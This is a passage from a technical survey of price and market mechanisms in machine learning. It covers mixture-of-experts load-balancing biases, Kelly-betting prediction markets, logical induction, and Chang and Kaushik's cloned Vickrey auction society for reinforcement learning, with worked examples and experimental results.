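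In the four-token example, all the tokens start with A. Each batch lowers A's bias by 0.001 and raises B's by the same amount, so the difference between them grows by 0.002 per batch. Token 3 switches to B after about 50 batches and token 2 after about 150. The biases then stop changing.

Wang and colleagues compared this rule with a balance loss on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The overload below is the amount by which the busiest expert exceeded its fair share, averaged over the layers:

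| Model | Method | Perplexity | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Balance loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Balance loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

Balance improves greatly, while perplexity improves by less than 1%. Wang and colleagues also tried making each change proportional to the imbalance, as a textbook price adjustment might be. This evened out the loads slightly more but did not improve perplexity.

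In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2025) later reached the same conclusion as Wang and colleagues about prediction, but not about balance. They trained 216 models of 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text to find good settings for each method. The bias gave a validation loss of 3.654, against 3.690 for the balance loss, or about 3.6% lower perplexity. But the balance loss spread the load more evenly, with an imbalance score of 0.074 against 0.089. The two studies probably disagree because they used different settings. Han and Zhong settled on a balance loss 1,000 times as strong as Wang and colleagues'.

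### What theory says about the bias

Han and Zhong showed that each expert's bias estimates the Lagrange multiplier (or dual variable) for that expert's limit. DeepSeek's rule takes one step per batch and carries the result over to the next batch, whereas solving the whole assignment problem would take many steps. If the router's scores never change and u is small enough, every expert's load ends up within E − 1 tokens of its fair share. In Han and Zhong's experiments, with 64 experts and about 262,000 tokens per batch, each load would be within 63 tokens of its fair share of 24,576.

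However, to be "small enough", u must be less than half the smallest gap between any two tokens' preferences for one expert over another. Those preferences lie between −1 and 1, so with 262,000 tokens, some gap must be smaller than 0.00001, which makes the limit on u hundreds of times smaller than the usual 0.001. The guarantee therefore does not cover the rule as DeepSeek uses it. Han and Zhong also analysed scores that vary at random, but for a version of the rule whose steps shrink over time. In both analyses, the scores do not respond to the bias. In real training they do, because experts change according to the tokens they receive.

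Hernanz's experiments show how far prices can lag behind demand. They used small models, with 55 million and 108 million active parameters, and Muon, an optimiser used to train many recent models. Early in training, the inputs to the first mixture-of-experts layer had a lot in common, so the router scored the same experts highest for every token. The bias took hundreds of steps to offset this, and meanwhile the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Subtracting the average input before routing removed the overload and barely changed the loss. Making the bias adjust four times as fast also removed most of the overload.

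Another solution is to calculate the price from scratch for each batch. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives such a method from the same dual problem. For each expert, the method ranks the tokens by how far the expert's score is from the cut-off for being chosen, then picks the bias that would let in exactly the right share. In the four-token example, it ranks the tokens by their preference for A and sets the price between the second and the third. Kimi K3 uses an approximate version because its developers found that a fixed step adapts slowly or oscillates.

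Neitemeier and colleagues tested their exact version on models of 7.5 billion parameters with 256 experts. In the worst layer, the overload over a full batch was 74%, compared with 92% when separate estimates from different machines were averaged. The exact version also improved text prediction on all six benchmarks they reported, though they trained only one model with each method. Within the small batches that individual groups of chips process, the busiest expert still received more than six times its fair share, because one price for the whole batch cannot match demand in every part of it. Adding a corrective signal to the router's gradients reduced this to about four and a half times.

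Recent open models often combine prices with penalties. According to Hernanz, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 use both a bias and a balance loss, MiMo-V2.6 uses only a bias, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only a balance loss.

### Prices without owners

The experts in these models hold no wealth. In BASE layers, a fixed formula turns scores into bids, nobody collects the payments, and every auction starts with all prices at zero. DeepSeek's experts do not bid. An expert gains nothing from a high price and cannot use it to attract more tokens later. The price measures how crowded the expert is, while backpropagation still determines how much the expert helped and how its weights should change.

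As a result, an expert can process many tokens while contributing little to the output. Hernanz describes another team's model, with about 60 billion parameters, that used the bias to balance its experts. Under AdamW, a widely used optimiser, the experts in the lowest mixture-of-experts layers received so little gradient that their weights shrank, until switching them off barely changed the model. A rule based on earnings might have removed these experts or sent their tokens to others, but the bias depended only on token counts. The team kept the experts in use by adding a second training objective early on, which required the output of the first of these layers to predict the text by itself.

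## What can be proved when wealth decides whose prediction counts?

In an internal prediction market, each unit's wealth determines how much influence it has, whereas the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer have prices but no wealth. The units, usually called traders, bet on an outcome, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A contract pays 1 if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so its price lies between 0 and 1, and the system uses it as its probability for the outcome. Traders who bet well grow richer and have more effect on later prices. Each bet pays out as soon as the answer is known, so no trader has to wait for another unit to pass the reward back. This makes such markets much easier to analyse than a bucket brigade.

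### Two traders and one bet

Suppose traders A and B hold 50 each. A gives an event a probability of 0.8, and B gives it 0.4. If the price is below 0.8, A would maximise its expected profit by staking everything, but a single wrong bet would then ruin it. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and over many bets it gives the fastest compound growth. For a trader with belief p facing a price c, the rule is:

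stake (p − c)/(1 − c) of wealth on the event if p is above c

stake (c − p)/c of wealth against the event if p is below c

At a price of 0.6, A stakes half its wealth, or 25, and B stakes a third, or 16.7. A's stake buys 41.7 contracts at 0.6 each, and B's buys 41.7 opposite contracts at 0.4 each. Together the stakes total 41.7, exactly enough to cover the payout whichever side wins. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that the price at which the two sides balance is always the wealth-weighted average belief, here ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6.

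| | A's wealth | B's wealth | Price of the next bet, if beliefs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 50 | 50 | 0.60 |
| If the event occurs | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.67 |
| If it does not | 25 | 75 | 0.50 |

The bet multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability that trader gave to the actual result, divided by the market's probability for that result. A therefore ends with 50 × 0.8/0.6 = 66.7. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, produces the same numbers. If the market starts by giving each trader's model a 50% probability of being the right one, the event raises A's probability to 66.7% and lowers B's to 33.3%.

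The market can therefore learn even if no trader changes its beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event that occurred half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had occurred. This happened only because money moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones.

### How close to the best trader?

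Bayes' rule is ideal if one of the traders has the right model, but a useful guarantee holds even if all of them are wrong. Let a forecaster's loss on each event be −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. If L is the market's total loss, Lᵢ is trader i's and wᵢ is the share of wealth with which trader i started, then for every trader

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

Regret is the difference between the market's loss and the best trader's. Multiplying the wealth changes together shows that trader i, who starts with a share wᵢ of the wealth, ends with a share of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ), where L is the market's loss and Lᵢ is the trader's. Betting only moves money between traders, so no share can exceed 1, and L − Lᵢ is therefore at most ln(1/wᵢ). The main step is credit conservation, which Schmidhuber and Baum wanted as a protection against cheating.

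With 1,000 traders who start with equal wealth, the regret is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. That is about the loss from giving ten events a 50% chance each. This limit holds for any number of events, even if an adversary chooses the results.

However, the bound compares the market with the best single trader, who may predict much worse than the best combination of traders. Suppose the event in the first example occurs 60% of the time, so the opening price of 0.6 is exactly right. B's prediction of 0.4 has a slightly lower average loss than A's 0.8 (0.754 against 0.778), so over thousands of events B ends up with nearly all the money and the price falls to 0.4.

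The guarantee also requires traders to follow the Kelly rule and to ignore their own effect on the price. If an accurate trader bets badly, a less accurate trader who follows the Kelly rule can win its money, and the market price then follows the worse forecast. The designer of an internal market can build the rule into the traders.

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as staking the full Kelly amount with a belief between one's own and the market's. When all 100 simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed more volatile and gave more weight to recent events. This would be a drawback if the event's frequency never changed, but could help if it did.

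### Prices set by a market maker

In another design, traders deal with a central market maker rather than with each other. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule works this way. The market maker publishes a probability for each possible outcome, and any trader may change these numbers. If a trader changes the probability of the outcome that occurs from p to p′, its profit is

b × ln(p′/p)

where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. Let b be 100, and suppose a trader moves the probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.8. It gains 47 if the event occurs and loses 92 if it doesn't. If it really believes 0.8, its expected profit is 19. Moving the price to 0.9 would give an expected profit of only 15, so the trader does best to report its true belief. Each trader in effect pays the score of the one before it, so the market maker pays only for the overall change from its starting probabilities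 to the final ones. If it starts with equal probabilities for N outcomes, it can lose at most b × ln N, or 69 in this two-outcome case.

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) connects prediction markets to online learning. In the standard online problem, an algorithm gives N experts weights that sum to 1. Each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. To turn a market maker into such an algorithm, Chen and Vaughan create one contract per expert. When an expert has a loss, the algorithm sells that expert's contract in proportion to the loss, which lowers the contract's price. The algorithm then uses the prices as the weights for the next round.

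With Hanson's logarithmic rule, this gives the Weighted Majority algorithm, in which an expert's weight is proportional to e^(−η × its total loss), where η sets the learning speed. From the bound on the market maker's losses, Chen and Vaughan derive a regret bound of 2√(T ln N) for N experts over T rounds. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is 526, or about 0.05 per round. Unlike the Kelly bound, it grows with the number of rounds, but regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the bound covers any kind of loss between 0 and 1.

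Prices must not react too fast. An algorithm that always follows the expert with the lowest total loss so far can pick the wrong one every time if two experts take turns being right. Learning algorithms usually avoid this with a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. Chen and Vaughan prove that choosing a regulariser is equivalent to choosing the market maker's pricing formula.

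These results have little bearing on rewarding units with wealth, because the market maker does the learning and the experts correspond to contracts, not traders. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) notes that Chen and Vaughan do not model the traders directly.

### A random forest as an untrained market

Several researchers have built internal prediction markets to classify data. These markets are often compared with random forests, which train many decision trees on random samples of the data and average their predictions. In *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, Barbu and Lay (2011) showed that this average is the price in a market where every tree has the same wealth and bets regardless of the price. They then asked whether letting the trees' wealth change would improve the predictions.

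Each trader was a leaf of a decision tree, which is the rule at the end of one path through the tree, and it bet only on examples that met the rule's conditions. This specialization lets a poor trader influence predictions where rich traders don't bet. In one demonstration, a market had to classify points as inside or outside a triangle. Three traders, each betting only on points beyond a different side of the triangle, were always right and became rich. Three others, each betting only on points on the inner side of the line through one side, were often wrong and stayed poor. Only the poor traders bet on points inside the triangle, and they agreed, so the market classified all 2,000 test points correctly.

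For the main test, Barbu and Lay used 31 public datasets, with 50 trees for each. In the simplest market, traders bet a fixed share of their wealth at any price. In two others, they bet less as the price rose, either gradually or with a sharp cut-off just above their own estimate. These are some of the error rates for the fixed-share market:

| Dataset | Random forest | Market of the same trees |
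|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 16.6% | 14.1% |
| Cylinder bands | 22.7% | 20.9% |
| Isolet | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Car | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Satimage | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Poker | 43.2% | 43.1% |

The fixed-share market was significantly better than the forest on 22 of the 31 datasets, the gradual version on 19 and the cut-off version on 22. None of the three was significantly worse on any dataset. But the gains were usually small, with a median of 0.2 percentage points for the fixed-share market.

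Barbu and Lay also tried the method on finding lymph nodes in 54 CT scans. They started with AdaBoost, which trains simple classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. They turned its 32 classifiers into 2,048 specialised traders. At three false alarms per scan, the share of nodes found rose from 79.6% to 81.2%, or about nine more of the 569 nodes. With too much training, the gain gradually disappeared.

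These experiments compare learned weights with a forest's equal weights or AdaBoost's weights for the same classifiers. They are weaker evidence for markets as such. Barbu and Lay proved that, with fixed-share betting and a suitable step size, the wealth updates follow the gradient of the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the correct answers. An ordinary gradient method could therefore search for the same weights. Compared with one rival method, implicit online learning, the market did have significantly lower error on nine datasets and higher error on none. *The Artificial Regression Market* (2012) extended the design from classes to numerical predictions, with a contract for every possible value.

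### How attitudes to risk change the price

Barbu and Lay gave each trader a betting formula. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, instead gave each trader a utility function, which measures how much the trader values different amounts of wealth, and derived the trader's bets from it. Traders with logarithmic utility are Kelly bettors, so the price is a weighted average of their beliefs. With exponential utility, the price comes from multiplying the traders' beliefs together.

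In *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012) tested a family of utility functions, some of which make traders more cautious than Kelly bettors. When traders are more cautious in this way, the market price gives more weight to outcomes on which many traders agree.

They also changed the payments to look for the best combination of traders instead of the best single one. Each trader divides its wealth equally among all the training examples and bets on them at the same time. If A and B bet this way on an event that occurs 60% of the time, A ends up with an average of 0.6 × 66.7 + 0.4 × 25 = 50, so the two stay equally wealthy and the price stays at the correct 0.6.

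Storkey and colleagues used the 20 trees of a random forest as traders and repeated each test 30 times on seven public datasets. They measured total log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities given to the correct classes. The market beat the forest on all seven datasets. On Waveform, the difference was 30 over roughly 1,070 test examples, so the market typically gave the correct class about 1.03 times the probability that the forest did. A market of neural networks did better still on three of the datasets.

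On the largest dataset, which consisted of images of letters, choosing cautious traders contributed more to the improvement than letting wealth change. On the small datasets, changes in wealth made no significant difference to accuracy. The trees were all about equally good, and Storkey and colleagues note that changing the weights matters more when some traders are bad.

### Prices for statements nobody has proved

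The most ambitious theorems concern reasoners with limited time to think. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from basic arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who has not calculated the digit should assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

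*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to define good reasoning under such uncertainty. Every mathematical statement has a contract that is worth 1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process publishes proofs as trading goes on. The traders are all the programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

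A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could buy one contract a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 0.5 on each new contract. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices.

Some statements can never be proved or disproved. If a market paid only for proofs, its prices would therefore reflect a statement's chance of being proved instead of its chance of being true, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing a trader's contracts under every combination of true and false statements that fits the proofs so far. Suppose each contract pays 1 if its statement is true, and a trader buys ten contracts on one statement at 0.2 and ten on another at 0.3, paying 5 in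 total. If a proof then shows that at least one of the statements is true, the contracts are worth at least 10, even if nobody finds out which one.

The reasoner sets its prices as follows:

1. On day n, it runs the first n programs on a list of all possible traders.
2. It scales down each program's orders so that the program cannot lose more than a fixed budget, and gives less weight to programs further down the list.
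3. It adds all the orders together.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 1/2ⁿ, whatever turns out to be true.

The gains over all days then add up to less than 1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined orders would exploit it too, so none can. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. This requirement also handles paradoxical statements such as "the price of this statement is below 0.5". Traders would buy at 0.4, because the statement would be true, and sell at 0.6, because it would be false, so over a series of such statements the price approaches 0.5.

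Many guarantees follow from the definition, because a trader could make unlimited profits from any pattern that prices missed and a fast program could detect. The price of every statement therefore settles, and in the limit the prices form consistent probabilities. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities promptly, even when their proofs are extremely long. It also learns to give 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if no fast method can predict the digits.

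Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The fourth step tries one set of prices after another, checking each against every relevant combination of true and false. With orders for only 100 statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Faster searches might exist, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can predict how long any logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a given theorem. Such a formula would let a computer decide whether any statement was provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

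### Promises of reward

A logical inductor only predicts. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to decisions. Their agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent also states how much reward it expects. To be rational in their sense, it must meet two conditions:

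- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.4 and the other gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1, which the agent cannot predict. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 yields a reward of about 0.5 per test, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it and must raise its estimate to at least 0.49. Since the agent's estimates may not exceed its rewards, it must then choose the digit most of the time. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the same choice overstates the reward by about 0.4 per test, so the agent may ignore it.

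A promise works like a bid in a first-price auction for the right to act. If the winning hypothesis paid what it promised and kept the reward, its profit would be the reward minus the promise. Hypotheses that promised too much would run out of money. Because the second condition requires endless testing, they would need a small outside income to try again. As long as this income averaged nearly zero per round, the winning bids could not exceed the rewards in the long run, as the first condition requires.

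Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually earns at least as much, on average, as any option with a guaranteed payoff. The same holds for options that pay at random. The agent can also handle payoffs that depend on its own choice. Suppose option 1 pays ½, while option 2 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 1 and 0 if it chooses option 2. An agent that knew its own choice perfectly would contradict itself, because it would always prefer the other option. This agent instead tests what each option promises, finds that option 2 pays nothing whenever it chooses it, and settles on option 1.

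The theory covers only the reward from the current decision. Under it, a coding agent that finds a faulty line and repairs it forty turns later would get no credit for finding it. The bucket brigade was meant to solve this problem.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent with limited computing power can meet their conditions. But if its hypotheses include every program below some time limit, the agent has to run more and more programs, nearly all of them useless, and keep testing those whose predictions are too optimistic. It could consider a smaller set, such as a few trained neural networks, but the guarantee would not cover hypotheses outside that set.

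The conditions also apply only in the long run. An agent could choose at random for the first million decisions and still meet them, just as a logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first million days.

### Where better traders come from

The Kelly bound applies from the first bet, but it assumes a fixed set of traders. If an event occurs 90% of the time and the most confident trader gives it a probability of 80%, no distribution of wealth can raise the price above 0.8.

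In theory, a designer could include every possible trader from the start. If a program 1,000 bits long begins with a share of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the wealth, the bound guarantees that the market's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 693, which is small over millions of predictions. The designer would not have to invent a good program, but the market would have to run all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, which is even less practical than Baum's random mutations.

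A market can still quickly shift wealth to a good trader from elsewhere. Suppose a newcomer starts with 1% of the wealth, and its average loss per event is 0.05 lower than that of the existing traders taken together. Under the Kelly rule, it will typically own half the wealth after about 92 events.

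## When does selfish bidding produce good decisions for the whole?

Traders in a prediction market are paid as soon as the answer arrives, but in a longer task, an action may be useful only because of what later units do. Holland, Schmidhuber and Baum all built markets for such tasks. According to Chang and Kaushik, nobody had proved that the bidding rules in these systems would lead to the best decisions overall. In 2020, with Matthew Weinberg, Thomas Griffiths and Sergey Levine, they designed a market based on the Vickrey auction, gave such a proof for it, and trained its bidders with deep reinforcement learning.

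### Every action is a bidder

Each unit in this market controls one action, such as "go left". A neural network looks at the current state and produces the unit's bid. The highest bidder acts and then sells the new state in the next auction. Its profit is

profit = reward + γ × income from the next auction − price paid

where γ is the discount factor. Losing bidders get nothing. Each unit learns to increase its own profit, and none of them trains on the total reward.

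The units have no running balance and profit is only a training signal, so no unit can go bankrupt. Unlike the Hayek machine, the system never creates new kinds of unit. What each unit does is fixed in advance, and it learns only how much to bid in each state.

### From one auction to a chain

The proof starts with a single Vickrey auction, in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other bid no matter what the rivals do.

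Suppose every unit values each state correctly, at the total reward to expect if that unit acts now and the best available unit acts at every later step. This value is the optimal Q-value, which Q-learning estimates. If all units bid these values, the unit with the best action always bids the most, so the whole system acts optimally.

The units don't start out with the Q-values, but the market can supply them. To the winner, a state is worth the immediate reward plus what it will receive in the next auction. If all the other units bid their Q-values, the current unit's valuation is

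r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is exactly its own Q-value. Its best bid is therefore this value too. The same holds for every unit, so none can gain by changing its bids alone. This makes optimal bidding a Nash equilibrium. It is no longer a dominant strategy, because a unit's best bid now depends on what later units bid.

Chang and Kaushik prove a stronger result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The last step is an ordinary auction for a known reward, so truthful bidding is dominant there. Ruling out all other bids at that step fixes the price that units one step earlier will receive for their product, so truthful bidding is dominant for them too. Repeating the argument back to the first step leaves optimal bidding as the only equilibrium.

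### Who pays the difference?

The proof needs the seller to receive the highest bid, but the buyer in a Vickrey auction pays only the second-highest.

In a two-step task with no discounting, unit A can first prepare the work for no immediate reward, or unit B can end the task at once for a reward of 80. If A acts, unit C can finish the work for a reward of 100, or unit D can finish it badly for 60. The best plan is A followed by C.

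In the second auction, C bids 100 and D bids 60, so C wins and pays 60. If A receives only this 60, preparing the work is worth 60 to A, so B wins the first auction with a bid of 80 and the system misses the better plan. If A receives C's full bid of 100, A wins the first auction, but the system has to supply the other 40 itself.

The extra money makes prices unreliable. C pays 60 whether it bids 100 or 1,000, so nothing stops it from bidding 1,000. A's action would then appear to be worth 1,000, and the system would choose it over an alternative really worth 900. Chang and Kaushik call such inflated prices market bubbles.

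Holland's bucket brigade has no missing money, but C gains by shading its bid to just over 60, so A's income is again too low. The three rules compare as follows:

| Payment rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | In the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | C pays and A receives just over 60 | Units gain by bidding too low |
| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | C pays 60, A receives 100 | Adds money and allows bubbles |
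| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | C pays and A receives 60 | Can undervalue a state even when bids are truthful |

Chang and Kaushik solve this with a design they call the cloned Vickrey society, which includes at least two copies of every unit. C and its clone both value the work at 100, so both bid 100. Because the two highest bids are equal, the winner pays 100 and A receives 100. At this equilibrium, all three rules give the same payments, credit is conserved and the best plan wins.

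Exact clones also compete until none of them makes a profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* objects that self-interested owners would therefore have no reason to join such a market or copy their own agents. This objection matters less inside a single learning system, where the designer creates the units and can make them bid.

### Equilibria with the wrong winner

The market can also have bad equilibria. Suppose the right to act is worth 1 to one unit and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first unit wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and makes a profit of 1. To win, the second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the worse unit keeps acting.

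Chang and Kaushik expected clones to discourage such overbidding. Clones don't rule it out in theory, since one copy could bid 100 while the other bids 0. In the experiments, however, a unit and its clone used the same network and drew their bids from the same distribution. A network that bid far too much would therefore usually face a similar bid from its clone and lose money.

### Bandits, chains and loops

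Each unit learned to bid with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely if it turned out better than expected. Bids ranged from 0 to 1.

The first test was a bandit problem, which has only one state and one decision. Four actions gave fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so these were the correct bids. The cloned Vickrey society bid closest to these values and made better choices than a Vickrey auction without clones, a first-price auction and a version in which units paid nothing. In every round, the experimenters left out some units at random, so that weaker ones sometimes won and could learn what their actions were worth.

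The second test was a chain of six states. The system started at the left end, could move left or right, and received 0.8 only if it reached the right end within 20 steps. None of the markets without clones learned the best policy. Under the bucket brigade, units kept their bids close to 0 to save money. Under the credit-conserving rule, each seller received only the second-highest bid, so the value passed back toward the start shrank rapidly.

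With clones, the bucket brigade and the credit-conserving Vickrey rule both passed the reward back along the chain. The credit-conserving rule learned fastest, and its bids were closer to the correct values than the bucket brigade's. The plain Vickrey rule produced bubbles even with clones, and the unit for moving left sometimes outbid the unit for moving right. The bubbles probably persisted because clones draw their bids separately, so the highest bid is usually above the second-highest and money keeps entering the market.

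A third test showed how the credit-conserving rule can fail without clones, even if every unit bids truthfully. The best policy was to move back and forth between two states, earning 0.5 per step. In the second state, the system could also stay put for 0.3. In the first state, one of the two actions led to endless losses, so its unit bid 0. That made the second-highest bid there 0, so the unit that moved the system into that state was paid nothing for doing so.

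As a result, the unit for moving back valued its action at only 0.5, the immediate reward. The unit for staying put could sell the second state to itself, so it valued its action at 0.3 plus the rival's bid of 0.5, or 0.8 ignoring discounting. It won every time, so the system earned 0.3 per step instead of 0.5. Adding clones led to a better policy.

### Against a monolithic policy

These tests compared markets with each other. Chang and Kaushik's only comparison with a monolithic policy was in a two-room gridworld, where the system had to open a red door and then reach a green or a blue square. It could use three pretrained, frozen skills: opening the door, going to green and going to blue. The researchers first trained the system with a reward only at the green square, then moved the reward to the blue square.

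The market learned the first task with less experience than a single PPO policy that chose among the same three skills, and it adapted much faster when the reward moved. A second PPO policy, which had to choose every small movement without those skills, never solved the first task. Its failure shows how much the ready-made skills helped, but it is weak evidence about the market.

The first PPO policy is the fairer comparison, but it used one network for all its choices, while the market had a separate network for each skill. During the switch to blue, more of the single policy's weights changed than the market's, and by larger amounts. The market's advantage could therefore have come from separate networks instead of trade. The test was also small, with only two choices to make and results averaged over three runs.

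The last experiment applied the market to images of handwritten digits. The researchers rotated each digit 60 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise, then shifted it up, down, left or right by 29% of the image's width. Six pairs of cloned units could each apply one rotation or shift. The market had to undo the distortion so that an already trained classifier could recognise the digit. The market received 1 if the label was correct and 0 otherwise.

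The 60,000 digits and eight distortions gave 480,000 possible images. The market reached an average reward of 0.933. It had learned to combine operations using only a reward at the end, but Chang and Kaushik tested no other method on this task, so the score doesn't show whether trade helped.

### Changing one decision without disturbing the others

In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why the market had adapted so quickly. They compared a learning system to a restaurant where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, only the second cook should change what they do, but in a learning system, bad feedback may alter all three decisions.

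Their definition of modular credit assignment uses algorithmic information, which measures how short a description of something can be. Two updates are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other. If δ₁ to δ_T are the updates for the T decisions in an episode, x is the record of the episode and f is the set of current decision rules, the condition is

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

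up to a constant. Here I is the information that the updates share beyond what x and f already contain. No program can calculate this quantity in general. Chang and colleagues therefore replace it with a test that needs no training. They draw a graph of how the learning method calculates each update and look for intermediate results that feed into more than one of them.

A fully modular learner must pass this test and also keep the parameters for different actions separate:

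| Learning method | What links the decisions | Modular? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient methods, including PPO | Action probabilities must add up to 1 | No |
| Temporal-difference learning over several steps | Several updates use the same sum of later results | No |
| Deep Q-networks | Actions share weights | No |
| Q-learning with a table | Nothing, if there are no loops | Yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Nothing, if there are no loops | Yes |

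Loops matter because two decisions that lead to the same state both depend on that state's price. The theory therefore wouldn't cover the market that moved back and forth between two states.

The cloned Vickrey society was the only method the researchers knew of that met both conditions with neural networks. But they noted that other one-step methods could easily meet them if each action had its own network, so an auction is not the only way to get modular credit assignment.

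### How well did the market transfer?

To test the theory, Chang and colleagues trained a system to open two or three doors in the right order, then switched one of the correct choices. In the three-door task, for example, the correct order changed from A, B, C to A, B, D.

They compared the market with ordinary PPO and with a control that the two-room experiment lacked, a version of PPO with a separate network for each action. This version still turned the networks' outputs into probabilities that added up to 1, so the networks' updates were not independent.

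All three methods learned the original tasks about equally fast. The market then adapted with less experience than the other two in all nine transfer tests, each repeated ten times. The gap was widest when the last of three decisions changed. Ordinary PPO needed 13.9 times as much experience as the market, and PPO with separate networks 6.1 times as much.

Chang and colleagues' records of the second version suggest why. When the last choice stopped working, the policy also unlearned its first two choices, which were still correct, and had to learn them again. In a market, the first two units' income would also fall for a while, but they could keep winning as long as their rivals bid even less.

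Another experiment tested forgetting by training the system on one task, then on a second that used different actions, and then on the first again. The market relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO. PPO with separate networks relearned it just as fast as the market, although it had been slower to learn the second task. Separate networks seem to have prevented most of the forgetting here, with or without an auction.

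The market took about six hours to train on 10 million samples, while either version of PPO took about three. On the original tasks, the market needed about as much experience as the other methods, so it took longer to train. In the best transfer test, it needed so much less experience that this easily made up for the extra time per sample.

The most useful missing comparison is with Q-learning that uses a separate network for each action. Such a learner would pass the same modularity test without auctions, second prices or clones. Without this comparison, the results support independent updates more strongly than they support trade. The tasks were also chosen to suit modular learners, because they required changing only one decision.

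### An equilibrium that learners may miss

The 2020 proof shows that optimal bidding is an equilibrium, but not that units will learn to bid this way. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that learners can miss the truthful equilibrium even in a single repeated Vickrey auction. In one simulation, an item was worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. Both used multiplicative weights, a method that favours bids that would have earned more in the past. Truthful bidding would have given a price of 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27.

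The stronger bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. The weaker bidder then lost whatever it bid, so it had no reason to raise its bids to 0.5, and they stayed spread between 0 and 0.5.

In a single auction, this affects only the price, because the right bidder still wins. In a chain, the price is also the previous unit's income, so a wrong price can cause a wrong decision one step earlier. Paying the seller the highest bid would not fully fix this. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the stronger bidder's bids end up evenly spread between the two valuations, so the seller would receive about 0.75 on average for something worth 1.

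This proof covers two bidders with different valuations, but not a unit and its clone, neither of which can reliably outbid the other. Clones may therefore help units learn the right bids as well as balance the payments, which would fit the results from the chain.

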